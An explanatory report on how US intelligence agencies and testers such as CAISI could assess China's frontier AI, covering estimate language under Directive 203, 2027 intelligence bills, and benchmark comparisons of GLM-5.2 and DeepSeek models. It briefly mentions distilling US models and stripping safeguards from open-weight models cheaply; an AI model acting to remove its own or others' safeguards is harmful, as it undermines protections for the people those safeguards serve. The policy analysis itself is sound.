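# How US Intelligence Can Assess China's Frontier AI and Its Ability to Automate AI Research

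## What an intelligence estimate of another country's AI is

An intelligence estimate is an analytic judgement about something that nobody can observe directly, stated with a probability and a level of confidence. Governments have long produced estimates of foreign armies and weapons programmes, and US agencies now produce them about foreign AI too, above all China's. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment named China "the most capable competitor". The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects, as researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, noted at the time.

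A president might ask how good China's best AI is and whether it could soon improve itself. To answer, an analyst has to assess four things separately: the models that Chinese developers have released, the models that companies or the state keep to themselves, the resources available for building more, and the ability to automate AI research. Each requires different evidence, and a sound answer about one can leave another unresolved.

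### Models and their makers

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the program that runs them. Developers train a model by passing huge quantities of text and other data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the weights until it performs well. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached.

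An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so customers see only the model's answers. A government tester can run an open-weight model thousands of times on government machines, and can retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards, all without the developer's knowledge. Testing a closed model means using the developer's own service, which the developer can watch, change or switch off.

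Most of China's models are open-weight. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. The leading US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) mostly sell closed models. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. That may be right, but companies that trail their rivals also have a commercial reason to give their products away.

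An "open" model can still be too large to run on a home computer. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model was too large for any laptop and needed data-centre chips, nearly all from US firms, as Chris McGuire explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

### The four objects of assessment

Released models are the easiest to assess because testers can try them. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best US models, but US and British government testers concluded that its cyber capabilities were closer to six months behind. Test results like these establish the minimum that Chinese developers can produce.

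Even the floor is less certain if a model was distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another model. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA said that China-based companies were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). McGuire points out that distillation recovers only part of the training process, so the copier still has to do the rest. But a distilled model's good score is weaker evidence that its makers could have reached it without US outputs, or that they could improve on it if they lost access to those outputs.

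Unreleased models are harder to assess. Every developer has a model for some time before releasing it, and a state might prefer that it never be released. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," the security specialist Alex Stamos said of the Chinese in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Stamos was warning against complacency and offered no evidence that such models exist, but tests of released models cannot rule them out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, observed in August 2026 that US companies disclose little about how their internal models differ from their public ones, and that the law mostly does not require them to. The US government therefore cannot count on US companies to tell it about unreleased models, and it has even less reason to expect Chinese companies to do so.

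An agency that learned of an excellent unreleased model would still not know how many copies the developer could run at once or whether the developer could train a successor. Those depend on chips, electricity, money and skilled people. The White House said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned US chips in Thailand. If so, the most capable Chinese model of that summer depended on hardware outside China that US policy might put out of reach, and testing the model would not have revealed this. An agency also cannot infer a model's capability from its developer's resources, since a company with plenty of chips may be using most of them to serve customers.

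The ability to automate AI research is the least visible of the four. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes this passage. Researchers now use AI to speed up their own work, and some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, according to CSET. Others see the same tools as ordinary software in a process that humans still drive. Because observers can interpret the same tools so differently, even complete access to a Chinese laboratory might not settle whether it can automate AI research.

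One difficulty is that research takes more than one skill. IFP distinguishes software engineering, which means writing code for experiments and training runs, from research taste, which means choosing experiments worth running. A model might be excellent at software engineering but have mediocre research taste. A developer whose AI has both skills might still lack the compute to run the experiments it proposes. IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, so whether a developer can automate research and whether doing so would speed up its progress are separate questions. A president could have an accurate report that China's best released model is six months behind and still not know whether the gap will be two months or twelve next year.

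Customers of intelligence do not always ask for all this. In December 2025, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed the *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), which would require US intelligence agencies to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgement, on Chinese AI within 180 days. The estimate would have to cover bias built into the systems, their training data and design, their use in influence operations and surveillance, the risks of their spread, and ways to counter their misuse. The list does not include how capable the models are or automated research.

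### How AI differs from a missile

Intelligence agencies developed many of their methods to assess weapons, which leave physical traces. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives two examples. A seismic station in Kazakhstan detected a Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020, despite Chinese efforts to hide it. For hypersonic missiles, the committee wants agencies to use American commercial test flights to calibrate their sensors and learn what such a weapon looks like in the air. Missile analysis is still difficult, and the committee worries that agencies are falling behind. But a missile has to be flown before anyone can rely on it, and sensors can record the flight, whereas training an AI model produces no explosion or flight to detect.

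The larger difference between AI and missiles is how they can be copied. Distillation works roughly by asking a model questions and training another model on its answers, and anyone who steals the weights has the whole working model. A country's AI could therefore improve sharply without the factories and test ranges that normally give warning.

Much of the technology is also publicly available, so analysts can get free samples, which no missile force would give them. But part of what the agencies must assess is running inside the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

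Private companies build AI, whereas a defence ministry orders missiles to a specification and keeps records of how many it has. An AI company advertises its product, and has reasons to overstate what the product can do and to conceal how it was made. The Chinese government itself may have only a rough idea of what the country's best AI laboratories have.

### Where the information comes from

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 agencies and offices that make up the US intelligence community. *What is Intelligence?*, a public primer from the director's office (ODNI), sorts their raw material into six kinds. Four of these kinds matter most for AI.

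Human intelligence comes from people, including spies, but ODNI notes that most of it is collected overtly, by military attachés and by officers who debrief travellers and others. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Imagery, mostly from satellites, can show a data centre being built. Open-source intelligence uses publicly available material, such as journals, company announcements and commercial databases. The other two kinds are geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with other information about places, and measurement and signature intelligence, which analyses physical traces and is more useful for assessing missiles than software. An "all-source" product draws on every kind of intelligence available.

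Testing a downloaded model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the material is public but the information does not exist until somebody runs the experiment. Secret collection matters more for the other three objects. IFP wants the agencies to aim it at the executives, research leads and computer systems of Chinese laboratories, and at the regulators and chip companies around them.

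### Probability and confidence

Analysts have to state their conclusions in a prescribed way, whatever their sources. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives two sets of terms for probability and ties both to the same percentages.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
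| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts should use one set of terms, and must add a disclaimer if they mix terms from different sets. The scale excludes 0 and 100%. Its bands vary in width, and some are wide. "Unlikely," for example, covers chances from one in five to more than two in five, and a president might want to treat those two chances very differently.

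Confidence is a separate matter. It describes how good the grounds for a judgement are: the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To keep the two apart, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A properly worded judgement therefore takes at least two sentences, as in this invented example:

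> It is unlikely that any Chinese developer will automate most of its AI research before the end of 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have few reports from inside the companies and because we assume that a shortage of chips will slow automated researchers as much as human ones. We would raise the probability if a developer shifted a large amount of compute from serving customers to internal experiments.

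| Part | Words in the example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "unlikely" | a chance of 20–45% |
| Event and date | "automate most of its AI research before the end of 2027" | what would prove the judgement right or wrong |
| Confidence | "low confidence" | the grounds are thin |
| Sources | "few reports from inside the companies" | why they are thin |
| Assumption | "a shortage of chips will slow AI researchers" | a supposition that fills a gap in the evidence |
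| Indicator | "a large shift of compute" | an observable sign that would change the judgement |

"Low confidence" here means that one good new source could change the figure a lot, not that the event is less likely.

The National Intelligence University traces the rules partly to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it. Congress demanded better in 2004, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. An estimate on Iran erred differently, stating "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that this sentence gives no probability and treats a future event as certain. The Senate committee's bill would write the directive into law.

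Two of the directive's other requirements are especially important for estimates of AI. Analysts must not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong, and they should examine alternative explanations with particular care where an unlikely event would have large effects. Automated AI research in a Chinese laboratory may be such an event.

### The decisions that depend on the answer

Decisions about export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, depend mainly on the estimate of resources. Tighter controls will hurt Chinese developers if they are short of compute, but controls on shipments to China will do less if those developers can rent compute abroad. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it knew of no formal mechanism for giving the President and Congress a full national security assessment before an important AI export. Its bill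 would require such an assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence.

Cyber defenders most urgently need to know when attackers will get a given ability. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model fairly easily. Once a dangerous hacking skill appears in a US model, defenders therefore have roughly until it appears in a Chinese model that anyone can download to fix vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the overall US lead was six to nine months. Defenders would have less time if Chinese military hackers had an unreleased model with the skill, and outsiders might not notice.

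The pace of US development is a newer question. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development deliberately. IFP, which takes the request seriously, warns that restraint by US companies alone could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese companies. The size of that disadvantage depends on how long the US lead is and how close any Chinese developer is to automating its own research.

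In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments also announced a regular dialogue, which the White House said was on "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council said was on AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Senate committee wants an intelligence assessment 90 days before the United States enters any AI agreement with a foreign government. A limit on automated research would require each government to know more about the other's AI than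 talks or a hotline do, because either could break the limit inside a data centre, with a model it never released.

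## What US agencies have said about Chinese AI, and which of them do the assessing

US intelligence agencies have published only a few sentences of judgement about China's AI. Outsiders have to rely mainly on two reports that Congress requires every year. One is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) last published in March. The other is the Defense Department's report on the Chinese military, most recently *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). Government testers and congressional committees have published more detail, but they use different evidence and follow different rules.

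### The DeepSeek surprise

Official views of Chinese AI changed abruptly in early 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had told US officials that it was four to six months ahead.

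Whether R1 disproved OpenAI's estimate of four to six months depends on which release of o1 is the starting point. R1 came out a little over four months after the o1 preview of 12 September 2024, which fits the estimate, but less than seven weeks after the full version of 5 December, which is too soon. Either way, R1 would have shocked anyone who thought four to six months was a comfortable margin, because four months is a short time and R1 was free to download.

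The low cost DeepSeek reported caused as much alarm as the timing of its release. The company said the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Donald Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that his company would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. In March OpenAI told the White House that the US lead was not wide and was narrowing. It asked for favourable federal policies in the same document, so it had a reason to make the competition look close.

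The Pentagon also changed what it wrote about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), officials had discussed these models a year earlier as a way to produce fake text, images and video. Chinese military researchers had complained that too few staff had the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content, and generative AI offered a way round that. In the December 2025 edition, officials wrote about general capability, reporting that Chinese developers had narrowed the performance gap with the leading US models during 2024.

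The Pentagon's account also makes DeepSeek look less like a small company that got lucky. The Defense Department wrote, without giving a source for the number, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series chips. In mid-2024, six months before R1, DeepSeek's researchers had published a paper on getting more out of an older cluster of chips, and in November 2024 the company put a preview of R1 online. Officials who were surprised in January had missed this public evidence as well as whatever DeepSeek kept secret.

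### Three published judgements

The US intelligence agencies issued their 2025 threat assessment two months after DeepSeek released R1. This section gives the assessment's main judgement on Chinese AI alongside those of the two later documents.

| Published | Written by | Main judgement on Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | US intelligence agencies | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 |
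| December 2025 | Defense Department | Progress in 2024 "narrowed the performance gap" with leading US models, but limited access to advanced chips constrained the sector |
| March 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community | China is "the most capable competitor" and "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" |

In 2025, US intelligence agencies said that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to lead in AI by 2030, a goal the Chinese government had announced publicly in 2017. On the official scale, "almost certainly" means a chance of 95–99%, but the agencies applied it only to the existence of the strategy. They gave no probability that the strategy would succeed. A year later they dropped the probability term and stated as fact that China had this aim. Neither statement is a forecast that China will lead by 2030.

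The phrase "most capable competitor" gives China's rank but not the size of its gap with the United States, and it would be true if China were two weeks behind or three years behind. The agencies also wrote in 2026 that the United States led in AI innovation, including the design of advanced chips. They listed China's strengths as a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships, which they said China was using to spread AI through its economy and abroad. A country can do that well without building the best model, and the agencies did not name any Chinese model or developer.

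Between 2025 and 2026, the agencies shifted their emphasis from particular misuses of AI towards national power. In 2025 they wrote that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. Defense One noted that in the 2026 edition they made AI a major subtheme and discussed it in increasingly strategic terms, but left out disinformation.

The Pentagon's report is more detailed. Officials listed five ways in which Chinese companies and the state were trying to overcome the chip shortage: getting better performance from weaker chips, stockpiling, buying through shell companies, building up domestic production, and acquiring foreign know-how legally and illegally. They also described how the military gets access to civilian AI through research funding, conferences, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

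The officials were sceptical of the AI features that Chinese manufacturers had advertised for drones and other unmanned systems, some of them at the 2024 air show in Zhuhai. They judged these features to be either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow uses, and found that people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or give them a lot of other help. Analysts assessed these weapons by comparing the manufacturers' claims with the products. For language models, the officials reported the direction of change but gave no test results.

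The report is also slow. Most of its material on AI describes 2024, but the Pentagon released it just before Christmas 2025, when R1 was eleven months old. That delay matters more for AI than for shipyards, because the best Chinese model can change several times between annual editions.

### What the documents leave out

None of the three documents gives the gap between US and Chinese models in months, attaches a level of confidence to its judgement of Chinese AI, or discusses whether Chinese developers could automate AI research. The 2026 threat assessment mentions AI research and development only to explain that it depends on advanced chips. It warns in general terms that humans must keep control of the machines and that the "risk of AI autonomy" needs careful engineering, but it does not connect these warnings with China. The Pentagon's chapters on technology do not discuss automated research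 either.

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for why the agencies have not published a figure in months, and it may be enough. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinated the 2026 assessment, offered policymakers further information in a classified setting, so the agencies may well have an unpublished figure.

Yet they publish figures and firm judgements about other things that foreign governments and groups try to hide. In the same document, the U.S. Intelligence Community projects that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It estimates that al-Qaeda has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. It also assesses that China's very secretive leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. In the passage on quantum computing, which directly follows the one on AI, the agencies state that no country has yet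 built a machine able to break current encryption, and that the timetable is unclear. They could have made a comparable statement about AI, such as that no country had yet automated AI research, or that they could not tell.

Secrecy may be why the assessment gives no number, but the agencies might also disagree on one or have too little evidence for one. Space might be another reason, since the assessment covers threats ranging from fentanyl to Arctic icebreakers and gives AI about a page. The published text doesn't show which explanation is right. The estimates in months that circulate in Washington, such as David Sacks's six to nine, therefore come from political appointees, testers, companies and think tanks, and it would be a mistake to cite them as the intelligence community's view.

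### Who does the assessing

The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), writes the agencies' joint judgements, including National Intelligence Estimates. The heads of the CIA, the DIA, the FBI and the NSA joined the director, Tulsi Gabbard, when she presented the 2026 threat assessment to the Senate, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Each of these agencies could contribute something different to an estimate of Chinese AI, and the assessment does not name any of them as the lead.

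| Body | What it can contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Human sources, and analysis that draws on all kinds of intelligence | Publishes very little |
| NSA | Intercepted communications; advice to US companies on securing AI | Publishes very little, mostly warnings |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | How foreign militaries use AI | Most frontier developers are civilian companies |
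| FBI | Investigations of espionage and theft inside the United States | Sees mainly what Chinese actors do on US soil |
| CAISI | Tests of US and foreign models | Needs access to the model |
| UK AISI | Tests of advanced models from any country | Needs access to the model |
| Congressional committees | Company documents, hearings, classified briefings | Members also have policies to promote |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is outside the intelligence community. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it an explicit foreign role. He told it to evaluate the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI, and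 to look for security flaws, back doors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' models. In July the AI Action Plan added evaluations of how closely Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship.

CAISI's mandate, which covers "the state of international competition," comes about as close as any public mandate to the president's question of how good China's best AI is. But CAISI is a small testing body with no spies or intercepts, so it can assess only models it can obtain. It is also not bound by the rules on probability and confidence in Intelligence Community Directive 203, so a CAISI statement that a model is some months behind is a different kind of claim from an intelligence estimate, even when the wording is similar. An intelligence analyst would treat CAISI's result as one piece of evidence among several.

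The British equivalent, UK AISI, started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gives the government technical evidence about the risks of advanced AI from any country, but it cannot block a release. It is useful to Washington partly as a second laboratory. If British and American testers examine the same Chinese model with different tests and get similar results, those results are less likely to be due to a mistake by one of them.

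### The House committees' report

Congress mainly uses intelligence rather than producing it, but on 20 November 2026 two of its committees published what amounts to their own assessment. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released the joint report after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents and briefings from the US companies Airbnb, DoorDash, which delivers food and other goods, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers.

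Much of the report is about how widely American companies use Chinese models. The committees found that companies use them because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on both price and performance. They attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that Chinese models can differ from others in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may not detect, so it is risky to rely on a single test score.

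The committees were far blunter than the intelligence agencies about China's AI capability. They wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in areas critical to national security, above all in cyber. Their main example was the newest open-weight model from Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. Its performance was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, a US model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees added that a user could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

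By the committees' dates, that is a gap of about five months on one skill, which hardly refutes "six months behind". Their objection to the word "safely" is stronger, because the US developer had kept Mythos Preview from the general public, whereas anyone could download Zhipu's model. Ordinary attackers therefore gained the ability when the Chinese version came out. The original comparison also came from a US company that competes with Zhipu. NIST's finding supports it only in part, since a model can be the best open-weight model without matching Mythos Preview.

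Two annexes cover Zhipu's connection with the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and state support for Chinese developers. Another annex is classified, so readers without a clearance cannot tell whether it contains stronger evidence for the public findings or deals with something else. The public text is also openly an argument for action. The chairmen compare Chinese AI with equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later spent $5 billion removing it from American networks. That history is a fair reason to take early warnings seriously, but it is not evidence of how good Zhipu's next model will be.

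Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI and UK AISI could no longer freely obtain those models for testing, and the US government would depend much more on secret collection to assess them.

### The intelligence bills for 2027

Congress also shapes these assessments through the annual intelligence authorization act, which sets rules and spending limits for the agencies. Senator Tom Cotton reported the Senate version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from the Intelligence Committee in May, and the committee explained it section by section in August. Three of its sections relate directly to estimates of Chinese AI.

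Section 603 would turn Directive 203 into law. The Director of National Intelligence can currently revise the directive, but only Congress could change the law. The section covers only all-source products, so it would govern a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI but not a test report from CAISI.

Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems, would run it. If the NSA learned that hackers were after a company's model weights, for instance, it would have a regular way to warn the company. The company might then find traces of the attempt in its own records, from which the agencies could learn something about what Chinese developers lack. The agencies would learn this only if the company reported back, however, and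 the Senate Intelligence Committee describes only sharing with developers, with no duty on them to share in return.

Section 709 is the most demanding for analysts. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to provide an assessment 90 days before an AI export licence, but the committee's summary mentions no power to veto the licence. To do this well, analysts would have to judge what a particular export would add to a foreign country's capability, including whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, and that is harder than judging who is ahead. Ninety days would also be a long wait for a commercial sale, so exporters have reason to resist the section.

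Other sections would change who does the work. Section 501 would let the NSA director "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security. Existing law describes the CIA's job in nearly the same words, so the NSA could take a larger part in analysis, beyond supplying intercepts for others to interpret. Section 606 would put a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and grants export licences. Section 704 would have the NSA's AI centre give outside researchers a place to test AI security, including by testing models before release. But section 604 would stop one intelligence budget from supporting analytic collaboration by non-profit organisations that take money from foreign governments, with exceptions for some governments. Depending on how agencies apply this rule, it could cut them off from some outside specialists who follow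 Chinese AI.

The House bill focuses more on the agencies' own use of AI. In July the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence approved a version that would greatly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. It would also designate a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer for the whole intelligence community, write the NSA's AI centre into law and expand its role, and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats and safety. Analysts who use the best US models every day would probably understand Chinese ones better, though the committee did not give this as its reason. The bill would also withhold intelligence funds from the US national laboratories unless they refused entry to anyone from countries of concern, including China.

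The most direct way to fill the gaps in the public record would be to order an estimate of how capable Chinese models are and how close Chinese developers are to automating research. Neither committee's summary lists such an order, and none of the Senate bill's eleven sections on AI contains one. The closest is section 709, which would produce an analysis only when someone applied to export something.

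As far as public documents show, neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill had been on the Senate calendar since 20 May, and the House bill had cleared its committee. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the President can sign it. In recent years Congress has usually passed the intelligence act as part of the annual defence bill, which it tends to finish in December.

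## Testing the models that Chinese companies release

Most of the public evidence about how good Chinese models are comes from government testers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows their method most fully. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

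### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Zhipu's online service or another company's copy. Zhipu therefore could not watch the tests or change the model. The results describe the downloadable file, and CAISI warned that testing through an online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

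CAISI ran the version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its users. Lower precision saves memory but can reduce quality. CAISI followed Zhipu's recommendations for the other settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer.

CAISI then repeated two tests for which Zhipu had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics problems). A much lower score than Zhipu's would most likely have meant a mistake in CAISI's set-up. CAISI reproduced Zhipu's results, so the model was running properly and the lower precision had done little harm. But both tests only involve answering questions, so they would not reveal a fault in the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The results on software and cyber tasks depend on that tool-use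 software.

The capability results came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Three cover competition mathematics and two cover science (GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience). Two cover software engineering. SWE-Bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real problems that users reported in public code repositories, and PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, measures whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other two cover cyber skills. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for a known flaw, and CTF-Archive-Diamond measures how many difficult security puzzles it can solve.

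CAISI used the US models in the comparison through cloud services because it could not download them. US companies train such models to refuse dangerous requests and add system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off and the trained refusals still in place. GLM-5.2 also kept its trained refusals, and a downloaded copy has no screening programs unless the user adds them.

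If the US safeguards had been on, a filter might have stopped a US model partway through a cyber task, making the Chinese model look closer to it in capability than it was. The comparison shows what US developers can build, which is more than their ordinary customers can use. Refusals do not explain GLM-5.2's low exploit scores. In a separate test of its safeguards, the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks.

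### One scale for models and tasks

Nine percentages don't show a president who is ahead, and a plain average would count a point on an easy test the same as a point on a hard one. CAISI instead uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

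> P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, a is its ability and d is the difficulty of the task. When a and d are equal, P is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 10^((a − d)/400). If one model is 400 points more able than another, its odds are therefore ten times as high on every task. A lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

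In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rated the model's ability at 800 on this scale, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of just under 30 points. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The table below applies the formula to three invented tasks.

| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1,260) |
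|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| 900 | 36% | 64% | 89% |
| 1,300 | 5% | 15% | 44% |

All three models usually succeed at the easy task, so a test of such tasks would barely distinguish between them. Testers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so CAISI records results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, then finds the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits them. For GLM-5.2, the grid covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including some older benchmarks that CAISI did not report for GLM-5.2 itself. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks allow CAISI to put the two on the same scale. The method can also score a model that has missed some tests, but the score is then based on fewer results.

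An analyst can do a rough version of the calculation by hand, treating benchmark scores as success rates. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, which gives odds of 80.1/19.9, or about 4.03, and 41.7/58.3, or about 0.72. The first is about 5.6 times the second, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(5.6), or about 300 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 92.9 and 91.4, which gives an odds ratio of 1.23 and a gap of about 36 points.

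This calculation is only an illustration, because PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes, and CAISI fits all the tasks together instead of converting averages. Still, the same calculation for other benchmarks shows how much the result depends on the test.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Lead of Mythos Preview in points |
|---|---|---|---|
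| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 300 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 276 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 188 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 180 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 89 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 36 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | −148 |

The lead differs across rows, which suggests that no single number captures everything about a model's ability, but some of the spread is noise. On SMT, a difference of fewer than two problems in 58 looks like a large win for GLM-5.2 because a tiny change in score near the top of a test changes the odds a lot. The GPQA difference is smaller than the margin of error. But the software and cyber gaps are far larger than their margins, so GLM-5.2 really was further behind at long practical tasks than at exam questions.

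The overall score therefore depends partly on which tests go into it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI weighted five domains equally, so competition mathematics counted as much as cyber. Equal weights are defensible for a general ranking, but an analyst who cared mostly about cyberattacks or automated research would want different weights and would probably find a wider gap.

### When a model has seen the questions

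A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the questions or the answers. Testers call this contamination. SWE-Bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from well-known public repositories.

Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark whose tasks no developer should have seen. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public test and 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 60%. By the hand calculation, Opus 4.6 leads by under 40 points on the public test and by about 130 on PortBench. Contamination would explain the wider gap, but so would a real difference in skill, because PortBench involves rewriting a whole program and the public test involves fixing one fault in a familiar library. Two benchmarks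 aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

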